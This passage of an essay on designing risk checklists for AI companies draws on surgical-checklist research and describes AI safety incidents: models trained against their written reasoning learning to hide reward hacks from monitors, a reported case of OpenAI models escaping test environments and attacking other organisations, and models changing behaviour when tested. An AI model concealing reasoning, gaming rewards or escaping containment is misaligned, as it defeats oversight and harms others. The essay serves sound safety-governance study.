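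Sometimes the information is easier to get without a checklist. A program can block any run that exceeds a limit on computing power, so nobody needs to ask the engineers about it. If a decision comes up only twice a year, specialists can review it themselves. A checklist is most useful for frequent decisions where employees have information that the software and the specialists lack.

The same reasoning applies to each question. At the invented company from the earlier calculations, careful employees fill in 3,600 checklists a year, so a three-minute question takes up 180 hours a year. If it fits one of the year's 50 risky decisions, the chance of catching that decision is about 39% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), and the company spends about 460 hours per risk caught, compared with about 560 when specialists review random decisions. A question that fits a risky decision only every other year is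 therefore a worse use of time than random reviews, unless the danger it covers is much graver than the others on the list.

Extra questions may also make people answer the rest less carefully. Suppose ten more questions reduce the share of careful answers from 80% to 70%. The company then catches 17.0 risky decisions a year instead of 19.4. To make up for this, the new questions would have to raise the share of risks that careful employees recognise from 60% to about 69%. The drop from 80% to 70% is a guess, and Koessler and Schuett do not suggest a maximum number of questions. Google used to require evidence that each new question on its launch checklist mattered, and this rule is probably more useful than a fixed limit.

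### Choosing the moment

A checklist works best at a point where people have stopped anyway and can still change their minds. The sign-out, the part of the WHO checklist that surgical teams neglect most, falls when they are especially busy. Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, tested a modified version against a control group in one surgical department. They concluded that the best time for the sign-out is immediately after the surgeon has closed the wound, before staff remove the sterile drapes.

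| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active participation, modified sign-out | 21 of 34 (62%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Active participation, control group | 53 of 76 (70%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Complete compliance, control group | 48 of 76 (63%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The redesign seems to have helped, and 18 of the 21 staff asked about it liked it. But participation in the control group fell by 23 percentage points without any redesign, so participation clearly varies a lot for other reasons. Tully and colleagues report all three changes as statistically significant, although the rise in compliance looks small enough to be chance given these counts. If the rise was real, teams in the control group completed the sign-out more often while fewer of them took an active part, which is a good reason to measure both completion and participation.

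The chosen moment is also a compromise, because the best time to get people's attention is not always the easiest time to correct a mistake. The team is still together around the patient, but if somebody discovers only then that a sponge is missing, the surgeon has to reopen the wound.

Staff must also be able to find out the answer when they reach the item. At Yekatit 12 Hospital in Ethiopia, the sign-in took place in a small side room before the patient entered the operating theatre. According to *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital*, staff therefore moved the equipment checks to the time-out, when the patient was already connected to the monitors. In the original order, a nurse would have had to guess or tick them in advance.

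A good time to complete the checklist for a training run is after the engineers have settled the configuration but before they submit the job to the computing cluster, when every setting can be looked up and is still easy to change. For a research paper, it might be a week before the submission deadline. A model that will be released for download deserves an especially early check, because the company cannot recall copies that other people have made.

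Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Microsoft publishes, attaches its items to meetings that teams already hold, such as go/no-go discussions and the review before launch. The first items come much earlier, when the team can still consider whether to build the system at all. Early answers go out of date, however. For factual questions, software can compare the final settings with those on the form and prompt the engineer to answer again if they differ.

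### Turning a vague question into a checkable one

Suppose a central risk team wants to improve the question "Have you considered effects on oversight?" on a checklist that engineers complete before a training run. The question is poor because anyone who has read it can truthfully answer "yes".

The team's first attempt is "Could this run make the model harder to oversee?" This is about the model rather than what the engineer has considered, but many engineers won't know what makes a model hard to oversee. The team therefore picks one mechanism. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program called a grader rewards or penalises what the model produces. If the grader penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving.

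The second attempt is "Could this run make the model's written reasoning less honest?" It names the mechanism, but an engineer still has to predict what the model will learn. The final version is about a cause that the engineer can look up:

> Is any reward or penalty computed from the model's written reasoning? (yes/no/not sure)
>
> Attach a link to the settings that show which parts of the model's output each grader receives.
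>
> If "yes", do not start the run until the central risk team has approved it in writing. If "not sure", ask the engineer on duty for the training code, who will go through the settings with you within one working day. If "no", you may start as soon as you have attached the link.

An engineer can still answer "no" without looking, but a colleague can now check the answer by opening the link, which was impossible with the original question.

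This mistake has happened in practice. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The training run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often, so the penalty probably caused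 the omissions. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

The rewritten question is an illustration, and no source shows that a checklist would have caught Google's mistake. The engineers presumably did not know that the penalty applied to the reasoning, so they might have answered "no" in good faith. The link would have helped only if somebody had opened the settings and understood them.

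OpenAI had a policy against directly grading its models' written reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), but found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes the same kind of accident at Anthropic. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on this reasoning in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority.

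Three leading companies have made this mistake, so it deserves a specific check. But OpenAI found its own cases with a new automated system, which supports using software more than it supports using a questionnaire. A company with a reliable program of this kind should run it before every training run and drop the question from its checklist, though it might keep the question for new kinds of grader that the program cannot yet inspect.

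### Closed questions for everyone and open ones for some

The rewritten question is easier to check but narrower. It misses other ways a company can weaken oversight, such as training a model to abbreviate its reasoning until nobody can follow it. A thoughtful engineer might have mentioned this when answering the vague question, but has no reason to when answering the new one.

Koessler and Schuett note that open questions can uncover unforeseen risks but take more expertise to answer well. The answers also take longer to write and read. A company that asks everyone only closed questions will keep missing the same unforeseen risks, but if it asks everyone open questions, many employees will write "none" or a sentence that fits any project.

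People can get more out of open questions by discussing them. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a training course for engineers, reviewers, policymakers and students. Participants start on a case with a deliberately incomplete checklist, which they have to add to themselves. In groups of up to seven, they debate which problems are the most serious. Prégent and Grinbaum offer this approach as an answer to the criticism that checklists encourage box-ticking.

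It is a sensible answer, although people may discuss a training case more freely than their own project. It also takes a lot of staff time. The practical exercise lasts 90 minutes, so a group of seven spends more than ten working hours on one case. Doing the same for all 4,500 checklists at the invented company would take over 47,000 hours a year.

A layered form can reserve this effort for the cases most likely to need it. Everyone answers a few closed questions, and only some answers lead to open ones. The first part of a form for training runs might look like this:

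| Question for everyone | Evidence to attach | What happens after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is any reward or penalty computed from the model's written reasoning? | Settings that show what each grader receives | The run waits for the central risk team's written approval |
| Can the model reach any system outside its test environment during the run? | Network settings | A security engineer closes the connection or approves it |
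| Do the training data include anything from the restricted biology collection? | List of data sets | A biologist reviews the data before the run |
| Is the company using this training method for the first time? | If "no", a link to an earlier run | The engineer goes straight to the open questions |

Any "yes" also leads to the second part, which has two open questions:

1. What could go wrong in this run that the first part does not cover?
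2. If you have underestimated a risk, what would you notice first, and who would be watching for it?

The engineer discusses the answers with a specialist, who can supply knowledge the engineer lacks.

A new method is more likely to have dangers that no existing question covers, so the last question in the table uses a fact, whether the company has done this before, as a rough sign of whether somebody should think more broadly. An impatient engineer can still link to an earlier run that was only vaguely similar, but a specialist can check the comparison.

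Suppose the first part takes ten minutes and the complete form takes an hour. If all 4,500 forms included the open questions, staff would spend 4,500 hours a year filling them in. With the layered form, they would spend 750 hours on the first part. If 8% of the forms led to the second part, those 360 cases would add 300 hours, for a total of 1,050. Neither total includes the specialists' time.

The weakness is that nobody answers an open question about a project that passes the first part. The company could reduce this problem by also asking the open questions in a random 5% of those cases, which would add 207 forms and about 170 hours. If the closed questions miss 20 risky decisions a year, the sample will contain about one of them. That is poor protection, but if the discussion reveals a new type of risk, the central team can write a closed question about it for everyone.

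### Rules that name a consequence

In their fairness checklist, Madaio and colleagues say that a team that finds a harm it cannot fix should document why, make contingency plans, and "consider aborting development". A team that considers this for ten seconds and then carries on has followed the instruction. A firmer item requires teams to escalate potential harms from sensitive or adversarial uses to leadership.

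The gentle wording suits a checklist meant to start a discussion, but it is less suitable for a danger that the company has already decided not to accept without review. A rule for such a danger should specify which step must wait, who can approve it, and how soon that person must decide. Without a deadline, a "yes" on the checklist could hold up a project indefinitely, and employees would learn to avoid giving that answer.

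The company also has to enforce the rule when doing so is expensive. Koessler and Schuett warn that introducing a risk assessment technique may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results. If leadership overrides the first three referrals that threaten a launch date, employees will reasonably conclude that further referrals are pointless.

Rules can also reward careful answers. In the example above, an engineer who answers "no" and links to the settings can start immediately, but a "no" without a link does not count as an answer. This takes a few minutes longer than carelessly filling in a form that requires no evidence, but the engineer gets quick and certain permission. Many EMNLP authors seem to have dismissed the question about risks with "not applicable", the one answer that needed no explanation. A company should check which answer on its form takes the least work, because hurried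 employees will probably pick that one.

### A "not sure" answer that brings help

A "not sure" option lets engineers avoid guessing, but it is of little use if no one follows up. Madaio and colleagues advise teams to "seek help" if they cannot sufficiently detect or reduce harms, but leave each company to decide whom to ask. A company can add a contact's name and a response time to its own form.

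Help also has to be available to staff who answer "not sure". If 5% of the 4,500 forms contain that answer, the company will receive about 225 requests a year, or roughly one every working day, and most might take 20 minutes to handle.

Employees also have to feel safe admitting that they don't know. At Yekatit 12 Hospital, staff removed the signature and date fields from the surgical checklist. They worried about having to answer for any harm if someone later found a mistake on a form they had signed, and expected a signature line to make colleagues less willing to use the checklist. They considered this and their other changes essential for the whole team to accept the checklist. This doesn't show that removing the signature improved compliance, and an anonymous form would make mistakes harder to correct.

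An AI company needs to know who filled in a form, because a specialist may have to ask them about it, but it could promise not to use "not sure" answers in performance reviews. Staff may also feel less threatened if the form asks for a link to the settings, which helps a colleague check the answer, than if it asks for a signature, which mainly identifies whom to blame.

### Who may change the questions

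Madaio and colleagues intend their fairness checklist as a starting point and expect teams to add, revise or remove items. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied this process with 13 AI practitioners from seven organisations. Adapting the checklist created new work for the practitioners and others involved, and opened up disagreements about values, but it may have helped the practitioners develop a shared language for talking about fairness.

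Some of this adaptation is worthwhile, because staff answer a question more easily if it mentions their own product. But it needs a time budget, because if 40 teams each spend 20 hours adapting a checklist, the company has used 800 hours before anybody answers a question. The study is too small to show how much time is typical, and it was about fairness, so disputes over catastrophic risk might differ.

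Madaio, Chen and colleagues also found tensions over who was responsible for adapting the checklist, which they connect to wider problems of accountability in responsible AI work. Unclear responsibility is especially risky when teams may remove items. A team with a launch date could call the most awkward question irrelevant and delete it. This would be worse than a careless answer, because the form would look complete and a manager would have no sign that anything was missing. A company has reason to guard against this whether or not the study found an example, because the risk comes from letting teams remove items.

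A simple precaution is to divide the questions into a fixed core, owned by the central risk team, and a part that other teams control. Those teams can add questions and examples but cannot delete anything from the core. If a core question does not fit a project, the team marks it "does not apply" and gives a reason. The central team should track these reasons across the company. If half the teams mark the same question this way, it may be badly written or they may not want to answer it, and somebody has to find out which.

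Each question should also have a named owner and a review date. Otherwise it may stay on the form after the company has changed its technology or automated the check. The company could drop a question on its review date unless the owner renews it.

The owner of a revised checklist can try it out on a few teams before giving it to everyone. Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Writing's on the wall*, describe a hospital trust that redesigned its surgical checklist, collected feedback, adjusted it and then introduced it in stages. Compliance improved to 91% for the sign-in and 94% for the time-out, and a second audit in December 2018 found 99% and 100%. Both audits found that the whole team was engaged in every case. These figures are far better than what observers saw at most of the hospitals discussed earlier, which might reflect an excellent redesign or lenient auditing. A small trial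 takes little effort in either case, and it can reveal a confusing question before thousands of people have to answer it.

Automatic expiry would be dangerous for questions about rare catastrophes. A question about a danger that arises once in ten years will look useless at almost every annual review, and an owner who judges it only by the problems it has caught will delete it. The owner could instead test such a question by describing an invented project that contains the danger and checking whether engineers notice the danger when they answer.

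## Explaining the purpose and checking real use

Employees who think a checklist exists only to protect the company answer even well-written questions carelessly. Koessler and Schuett recommend countering superficial use by communicating the checklist's purpose well. Hospital studies suggest that this helps, but it has failed often enough that a company also needs to check how people use the checklist.

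### What to explain, and who should explain it

*Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (Conley, Singer and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews in late 2009 with surgeons and the people leading the surgical checklist's introduction at five hospitals in Washington State. The researchers concluded that success depended on whether these leaders could persuasively explain why staff should use the checklist and show them how, adapting their help along the way. Staff accepted the checklist and used it thoroughly when leaders did both, but when leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned it, even though the hospital required it.

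This is plausible, but interviews at five hospitals can't establish cause and effect. Leaders who succeeded may have had more cooperative colleagues and wrongly credited their own explanations. In Ontario, nearly all the hospitals ran an educational programme or something similar, and complications hardly changed.

An AI company can explain why a checklist question exists by telling staff about the mistake that prompted it. Engineers who hear that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accidentally let a grader score a model's written reasoning will know what to look for. A slogan about safety being everyone's responsibility doesn't help them answer the questions. To show staff how to use the checklist, someone could fill one out in front of them, preferably for a project where the obvious answer turned out to be wrong.

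Employees also need to know who reads their answers, how soon, and how long a "yes" usually delays a project. An engineer who imagines a two-week wait has more reason to answer "no" than one who knows that most referrals take two days.

The explanation probably works best if it comes from someone who sets deadlines. Fierce Healthcare's *Why surgical checklists often fail* relays advice to win over senior surgeons and anaesthetists, who could otherwise resist the checklist. The equivalent at an AI company might be the head of research. If they praise the checklist but complain a few days later that a form is holding up a launch, staff will remember the complaint.

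Explaining a checklist's purpose doesn't remove every reason to resist it. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) draws on 112 hours of observation and interviews with 39 staff at two British university hospitals and one in Africa. Many staff valued the checklist, but some at every hospital resented it, and hierarchy made it harder to introduce. A nurse may understand why the team should pause but still not want to interrupt a surgeon.

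### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, went much further than explaining. *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2011) describes a national programme in which the agency's National Center for Patient Safety trained operating-room staff as teams. Each hospital spent two months preparing, held a one-day session and then received a year of quarterly coaching. Teams had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and both included checklists.

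In *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical mortality*, Neily, Mills and Young-Xu (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet received it, using data on 182,409 operations. After adjustment for patients' risk, deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals, an 18% reduction. In the untrained hospitals, they fell from 15 to 14, a 7% reduction that could easily have been due to chance. In *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found that complications also fell.

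Both groups ended at the same death rate, so the trained hospitals may have had more room to improve. But when the researchers matched similar hospitals, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. Deaths also fell by about 0.5 more per 1,000 operations with each further quarter of the programme, which suggests that both the initial session and the coaching mattered. However, hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, and the study can't separate the effect of explaining from those of practice, briefings and checklists.

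A company could try something similar with an hour of training per employee. Suppose the 4,500 checklists at the invented company come from 225 employees who complete 20 each, and the training raises the share of careful answers from 80% to 85%. The company would then catch about 1.2 more risky decisions a year. The training would take 225 hours, the additional careful answers another 225 and the extra referrals about 60, or roughly 510 hours in total. Specialists would need about 675 hours of random reviews to catch as many. The five-point rise is a guess, but the company could measure the real one with the audits described below.

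### What happens to people who raise a flag

Of the 200 referrals that the invented company receives each year, 178 are false alarms. Nearly nine in ten employees who report a concern therefore lose time and learn that their project was harmless. Unless somebody tells them that the referral was still reasonable, many will conclude that they should have answered "no".

The central risk team should at least tell each of them what it decided and why. At ten minutes per referral, this would take about 33 hours a year. The team can also use the year's 22 justified referrals to show everybody else that the checklist finds real problems. Fierce Healthcare recommends that hospitals give staff this kind of evidence, such as falling infection rates. An AI company has no infection rate to report, so it needs to use individual cases as evidence.

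Good feedback does little good if managers ignore the warning. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report. Executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

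These employees recognised a danger and told the right people without any checklist, so better questions would not have helped. The problem was a low *r*, the chance in the earlier formula that somebody acts on a flag. If *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the invented company catches 6.5 risky decisions a year instead of 19.4, even when employees answer just as carefully.

Some companies promise to protect staff who speak up. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic commits to letting staff notify its Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously if they think the company is breaking its safety policy. It also promises a policy against retaliation, with a route to the board for complaints about that officer. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also offers anonymous reporting. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't commit to non-retaliation.

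Such promises mostly cover people who report that somebody has broken a rule. An engineer who answers "not sure" and delays a launch by three days has a more ordinary problem, because the team may miss its target and blame the engineer. The company could extend the team's deadline by the length of the review. It should do this even when the concern turns out to be a false alarm, because the engineer couldn't have known that in advance.

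Employees also watch what happens to their colleagues. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the risks of self-regulation.

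The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But an employee who doesn't know them may decide it is safer to tick "no". A company that dismisses people who work on safety therefore needs to explain, as far as it legally can, what they did wrong and what other staff may still do.

### Watching the checklist in use

The most direct way to detect superficial use is to watch staff use the checklist. In the Austrian hospital study described earlier, Sendlhofer and colleagues sent independent observers into operating theatres for "snapshot audits". The observers followed all three parts of the checklist, rated compliance on a four-point scale for each audit day and reported possible improvements. An audit like this takes someone a few days and gives staff something specific to change.

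People may behave better when they expect an observer. At a hospital in Sri Lanka, auditors told staff that an audit was coming but not when. *Enhancing Surgical Safety* argues that if staff guessed the dates and improved their behaviour, this would show that they understood the checklist's importance. That may be true, but the audit would then measure what staff can do rather than what they usually do.

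A company can compare the answers engineers give while somebody watches with those they give alone to help work out why they fill in a checklist badly. Engineers who answer badly even when watched probably lack knowledge or find the form confusing. If they answer well only when watched, the cause is more likely to be time pressure or a belief that nobody reads the form.

Observers also need to decide what counts as good use. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes WHOBARS, a hospital rating scale for how staff behave while they carry out the checklist. "Behaviourally anchored" means that the ratings come with a description of typical behaviour, which makes two observers more likely to agree. For an AI team discussing a checklist, the lowest rating might describe one person reading out the questions and answering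 them alone. A middle rating might describe several people contributing, and the highest might describe a team that disagrees about an answer and looks it up.

This works for meetings, but engineers complete many forms alone. For those, a company could use software records, much as investigators used the flight recorder after the Bedford crash. For a question about which parts of a model's output each grader receives, the records can show whether anybody opened the settings before answering, but not whether that person understood them.

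Video recordings of surgical teams in Copenhagen showed how little of the checklist they said aloud. A company could likewise record the meetings where teams discuss open questions. But people may say less if they expect their manager to see the recording, which would weaken the discussion it is meant to check. A company that records these meetings should let only the auditors see the recordings, and delete them once the auditors have rated them.

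### Auditing a random sample of forms

When someone completes a checklist alone, the best check is to have a second person evaluate the same project without seeing the first person's answers. Like an AI reviewer, the second person needs the project's plans, code and settings.

An audit should also cover decisions for which nobody completed a form. In the Ethiopian study mentioned earlier, *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, auditors counted operations with no checklist. Of the 1,603 operations whose charts they examined, 1,083 had a checklist and 659, or 41% of the total, had a complete one. An AI company should likewise sample from a list of decisions, such as all training runs, as well as from the completed forms.

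The central risk team at the invented company can review 300 cases a year and receives about 200 referrals, so it has time for 100 audits. Suppose it picks these at random from the 4,300 forms that raised no flag. A specialist evaluates each project, compares the result with the form and asks the employee how they chose their answers. In 30 cases, the specialist concludes that the employee did no real check.

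The best estimate is then that 30% of the unflagged forms are careless. The margin of error, for 95% confidence, is

**1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09**

so the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. This is precise enough to show that the company has a serious problem, but not to tell whether a small change to the form has helped. With 400 audits, the margin would be about half as large, but the audits would take 2,000 hours instead of 500.

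Ruling out a widespread problem takes fewer audits than ruling out a rare one. If 10% of forms were careless, a random sample of 29 would include at least one careless form 95% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). A company that audits 29 randomly chosen forms and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of its forms are careless, provided that its auditors can recognise carelessness.

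Auditors often won't recognise a carelessly completed form, because an employee can think of a convincing explanation afterwards. If auditors recognise only 60% of careless forms and wrongly suspect 5% of careful ones, 30 suspicious forms out of 100 imply about 45 careless ones (0.6 × 45 + 0.05 × 55 ≈ 30). Two auditors could assess some of the same forms separately to show how reliable their judgement is.

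Even a good audit catches few of the risks that employees missed. The 4,300 unflagged forms include about 23 risky decisions, so an annual sample of 100 would include one about every two years. The audit mainly measures how people use the checklist. It may also encourage them to use it better, since an employee who completes 20 forms a year has about a 38% chance of having at least one audited.

Managers may want to rank teams by their results, but small samples are too imprecise for this. If auditors examine ten forms from one team and find three careless ones, the true share of careless forms could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a team could rank last by chance.

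The percentage of cases in which two people agree can also mislead. Suppose an employee answers "no" for 100 projects without thinking, and a specialist would have flagged five of them. They agree in 95% of cases, but kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that the Spanish hospital study used, is zero because the employee's answers contain no information about which projects are risky. A company should therefore look separately at the projects the specialist flagged. To find enough of them, it may have to audit more of the projects that seem dangerous.

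### Planted cases

Real risks are rare, so a company may have to create fake ones to test its staff. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapon. This measures their performance and reminds them what they are looking for.

An AI company can test its checklist on fictional projects, as in the test suggested earlier for questions about rare dangers. If 30 of 50 engineers notice the danger hidden in one project, the checklist catches that kind of risk about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Engineers know what they are working on, so the company can't pass off a fictional project as one of their own, and they will know they are being tested. The result therefore shows how well they answer when they try, and they will probably miss more dangers on real forms.

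Reviewers are easier to test because they receive forms from people they don't know. The company could add a completed test form to their queue that lists "negligible harm" in the answers but a collection of dangerous pathogen data in the project description. If nobody notices the mismatch, the reviewers are probably skimming.

If software fills in factual answers on the checklist, the company could occasionally insert a wrong one and see whether the engineer corrects it. The software would have to restore the correct answer before the project goes ahead, so that the test doesn't cause a real accident.

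Planted test cases waste some time and may annoy people who feel tricked. The company can reduce both problems by telling staff that tests will happen, running only a few and revealing each one straight afterwards. If it punishes people who fail, they will focus on spotting tests instead of risks.

### Suspicious patterns in the data

Software can check every form for signs of careless use, such as very short completion times, text identical to the employee's last form, or the same answer throughout. If the change history shows that an employee switched from "not sure" to "no" seconds after seeing that there would be a wait, somebody should ask why, although the employee may just have found the answer.

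Suppose 900 of the 4,500 forms are careless, and people complete half of these in under two minutes. They also complete 5% of the 3,600 careful forms that fast, perhaps because they prepared their answers elsewhere. That makes 630 very quick forms, of which 450, or 71%, are careless. An auditor who starts with these will find careless forms far more often than one who picks forms at random.

But these patterns miss the other 450 careless forms and wrongly flag 180 careful employees. Once staff learn that the company measures time, some will leave the form open for a while before submitting it. The patterns are therefore better for choosing which forms to audit than for judging people, and the company also needs the random sample to estimate how many careless forms they miss. It should also expect these signs to become weaker when AI drafts the answers.

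### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has proposed a much more thorough process than a checklist for its largest training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. OpenAI aspires to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that such a case is hard to make rigorous for AI. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models around the same time, after reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas.

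*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another Chinese article, by 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation has to cover how the company prevents bad behaviour from developing in training, isolates the model, and monitors it during the run. To prevent bad behaviour, for instance, the company should use AI agents to find and fix training tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. It should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

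Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

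This addresses what went wrong with the two employees' e-mails. Executives can ignore an e-mail, but if a training team has to answer a written dissent, others can see when it hasn't. With the veto, one worried leader also doesn't have to persuade the others.

A colleague who has to write a dissent for every run may start raising objections that are easy to answer. The three reviewers who can veto a run read the same documents and work under the same launch date, so they are likely to miss the same problems. Their vetoes therefore protect less than three independent ones would. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice, and the published descriptions contain no figures on how often a dissent or a veto has changed a run.

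Compared with a risk checklist, this is a centralised review. It suits a company that makes a few very large decisions a year. If a dissent took 20 hours, writing one for each of the 4,500 checklists at the invented company would take 90,000 hours, or more than a fifth of the working time of 225 employees. But a company could adapt several features for smaller decisions:

| OpenAI's guidelines for training runs | Possible version for a checklist |
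|---|---|
| A colleague writes a dissent and the training team responds | For referred cases only, a colleague writes the best objection in one paragraph |
| Each senior reviewer can veto the run | One named specialist can stop the project |
| Leaders' performance reviews cover the safety case and incidents | Managers' reviews cover how their teams use the checklist and handle referrals |
| The run pauses if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | A referral that nobody answers in time goes to a named senior manager |
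| Auditors get enough access to verify the safety case | Auditors see the project's files as well as the form |

The one-paragraph objection seems the most promising. It would bring in somebody who didn't write the form, and at half an hour for each of 200 referrals, it would take 100 hours a year. Colleagues could also write objections to a small random sample of unflagged forms, where a missed risk is harder to notice.

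If a manager's performance rating depends on how many risks the team reports, the manager will want either very few or very many. If the rating depends on incidents, people may hide them. A safer review would assess whether the manager gave staff time to answer, followed the decisions on referrals and corrected problems that auditors found.

Automatically pausing work over an unanswered checklist referral delays the employee who answered honestly, whereas pausing a training run over an unanswered alert delays the leaders who failed to respond. An overdue referral should therefore go to a senior manager, whose own time is then at stake.

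### What outsiders now ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, and staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Companies should also act on internal reports and not retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities. The code does not treat these examples as a pass-or-fail test, and a survey question such as "Do you know what happens to your checklist answers?" would fit well among them.

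Most published policies contained little of this when Stelling and colleagues scored them in December 2025, and even the better scores were for modest commitments. Anthropic scored 50% for requiring periodic information security training, and xAI scored the same for saying it might survey employees about important future developments. Nvidia, which scored 75%, also planned regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. The interviews could reveal concerns that engineers wouldn't write on a form.

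California's law on frontier AI lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect this to produce better evidence for future rules (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines may encourage companies to follow their procedures, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. For example, it is safer to promise that every team will complete a risk checklist, which a company can prove with a database, than that every team will evaluate its risks carefully, which could be disputed.

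These frameworks also have gaps in what they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to the European and Californian rules, applies to models the company has released and some it uses internally. It may not cover an engineer's choice of training method months earlier.

Whether external auditors can detect superficial use also depends on what the six companies in the White House agreement ask them to examine. Auditors could repeat the random audit described above if they had access to project files, but not if they saw only policies and completed forms.

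### Whether audits create more box-ticking

Power's theory of auditing suggests an objection to these checks. If employees already fill in a form to satisfy the central risk team, an audit gives them a second group to satisfy. They may add links, longer explanations and meeting minutes, which take time but don't require anybody to think about risk.

Auditors who examine only records can mistake better documentation for better use of a checklist. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that at a hospital in Sudan, the records of the first 101 operations in an audit mentioned team introductions in only 22. The hospital then trained staff, gave them regular feedback and standardised the documentation before it audited again. If records improve after a programme like that, staff may be introducing themselves more often, or they may just be recording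 it more often. G42 promises independent internal audits of compliance with its policy, but Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that checking compliance is different from checking whether the safeguards work.

But auditors can watch the work instead of examining records, as they did with operations in Adelaide. The improvement they saw could not have come from better paperwork, because the records had been perfect from the start. The study had no comparison group, so changes other than the new form and the coaching may have contributed.

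Audits are less likely to become a ritual if employees can't prepare for them and have little to fear from them. If auditors choose forms at random and ask about the project itself, employees gain nothing by writing longer explanations on the form. The company can share individual results only with the employee and a coach, and give senior management a single figure for the whole company. Teams have less reason to manufacture evidence if they never receive a public score. However, the company should say in advance that it will not treat deliberate falsification as a coaching matter.

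Auditors should also be able to recommend deleting a question if careful and careless employees give the same answer to it and the answer never affects a decision. A question about a rare catastrophe should stay if planted cases show that it works. If a year of audits leads to no deleted question, no corrected answer and no changed decision, the company would probably do better to spend those 500 hours reviewing projects that have never had a checklist.
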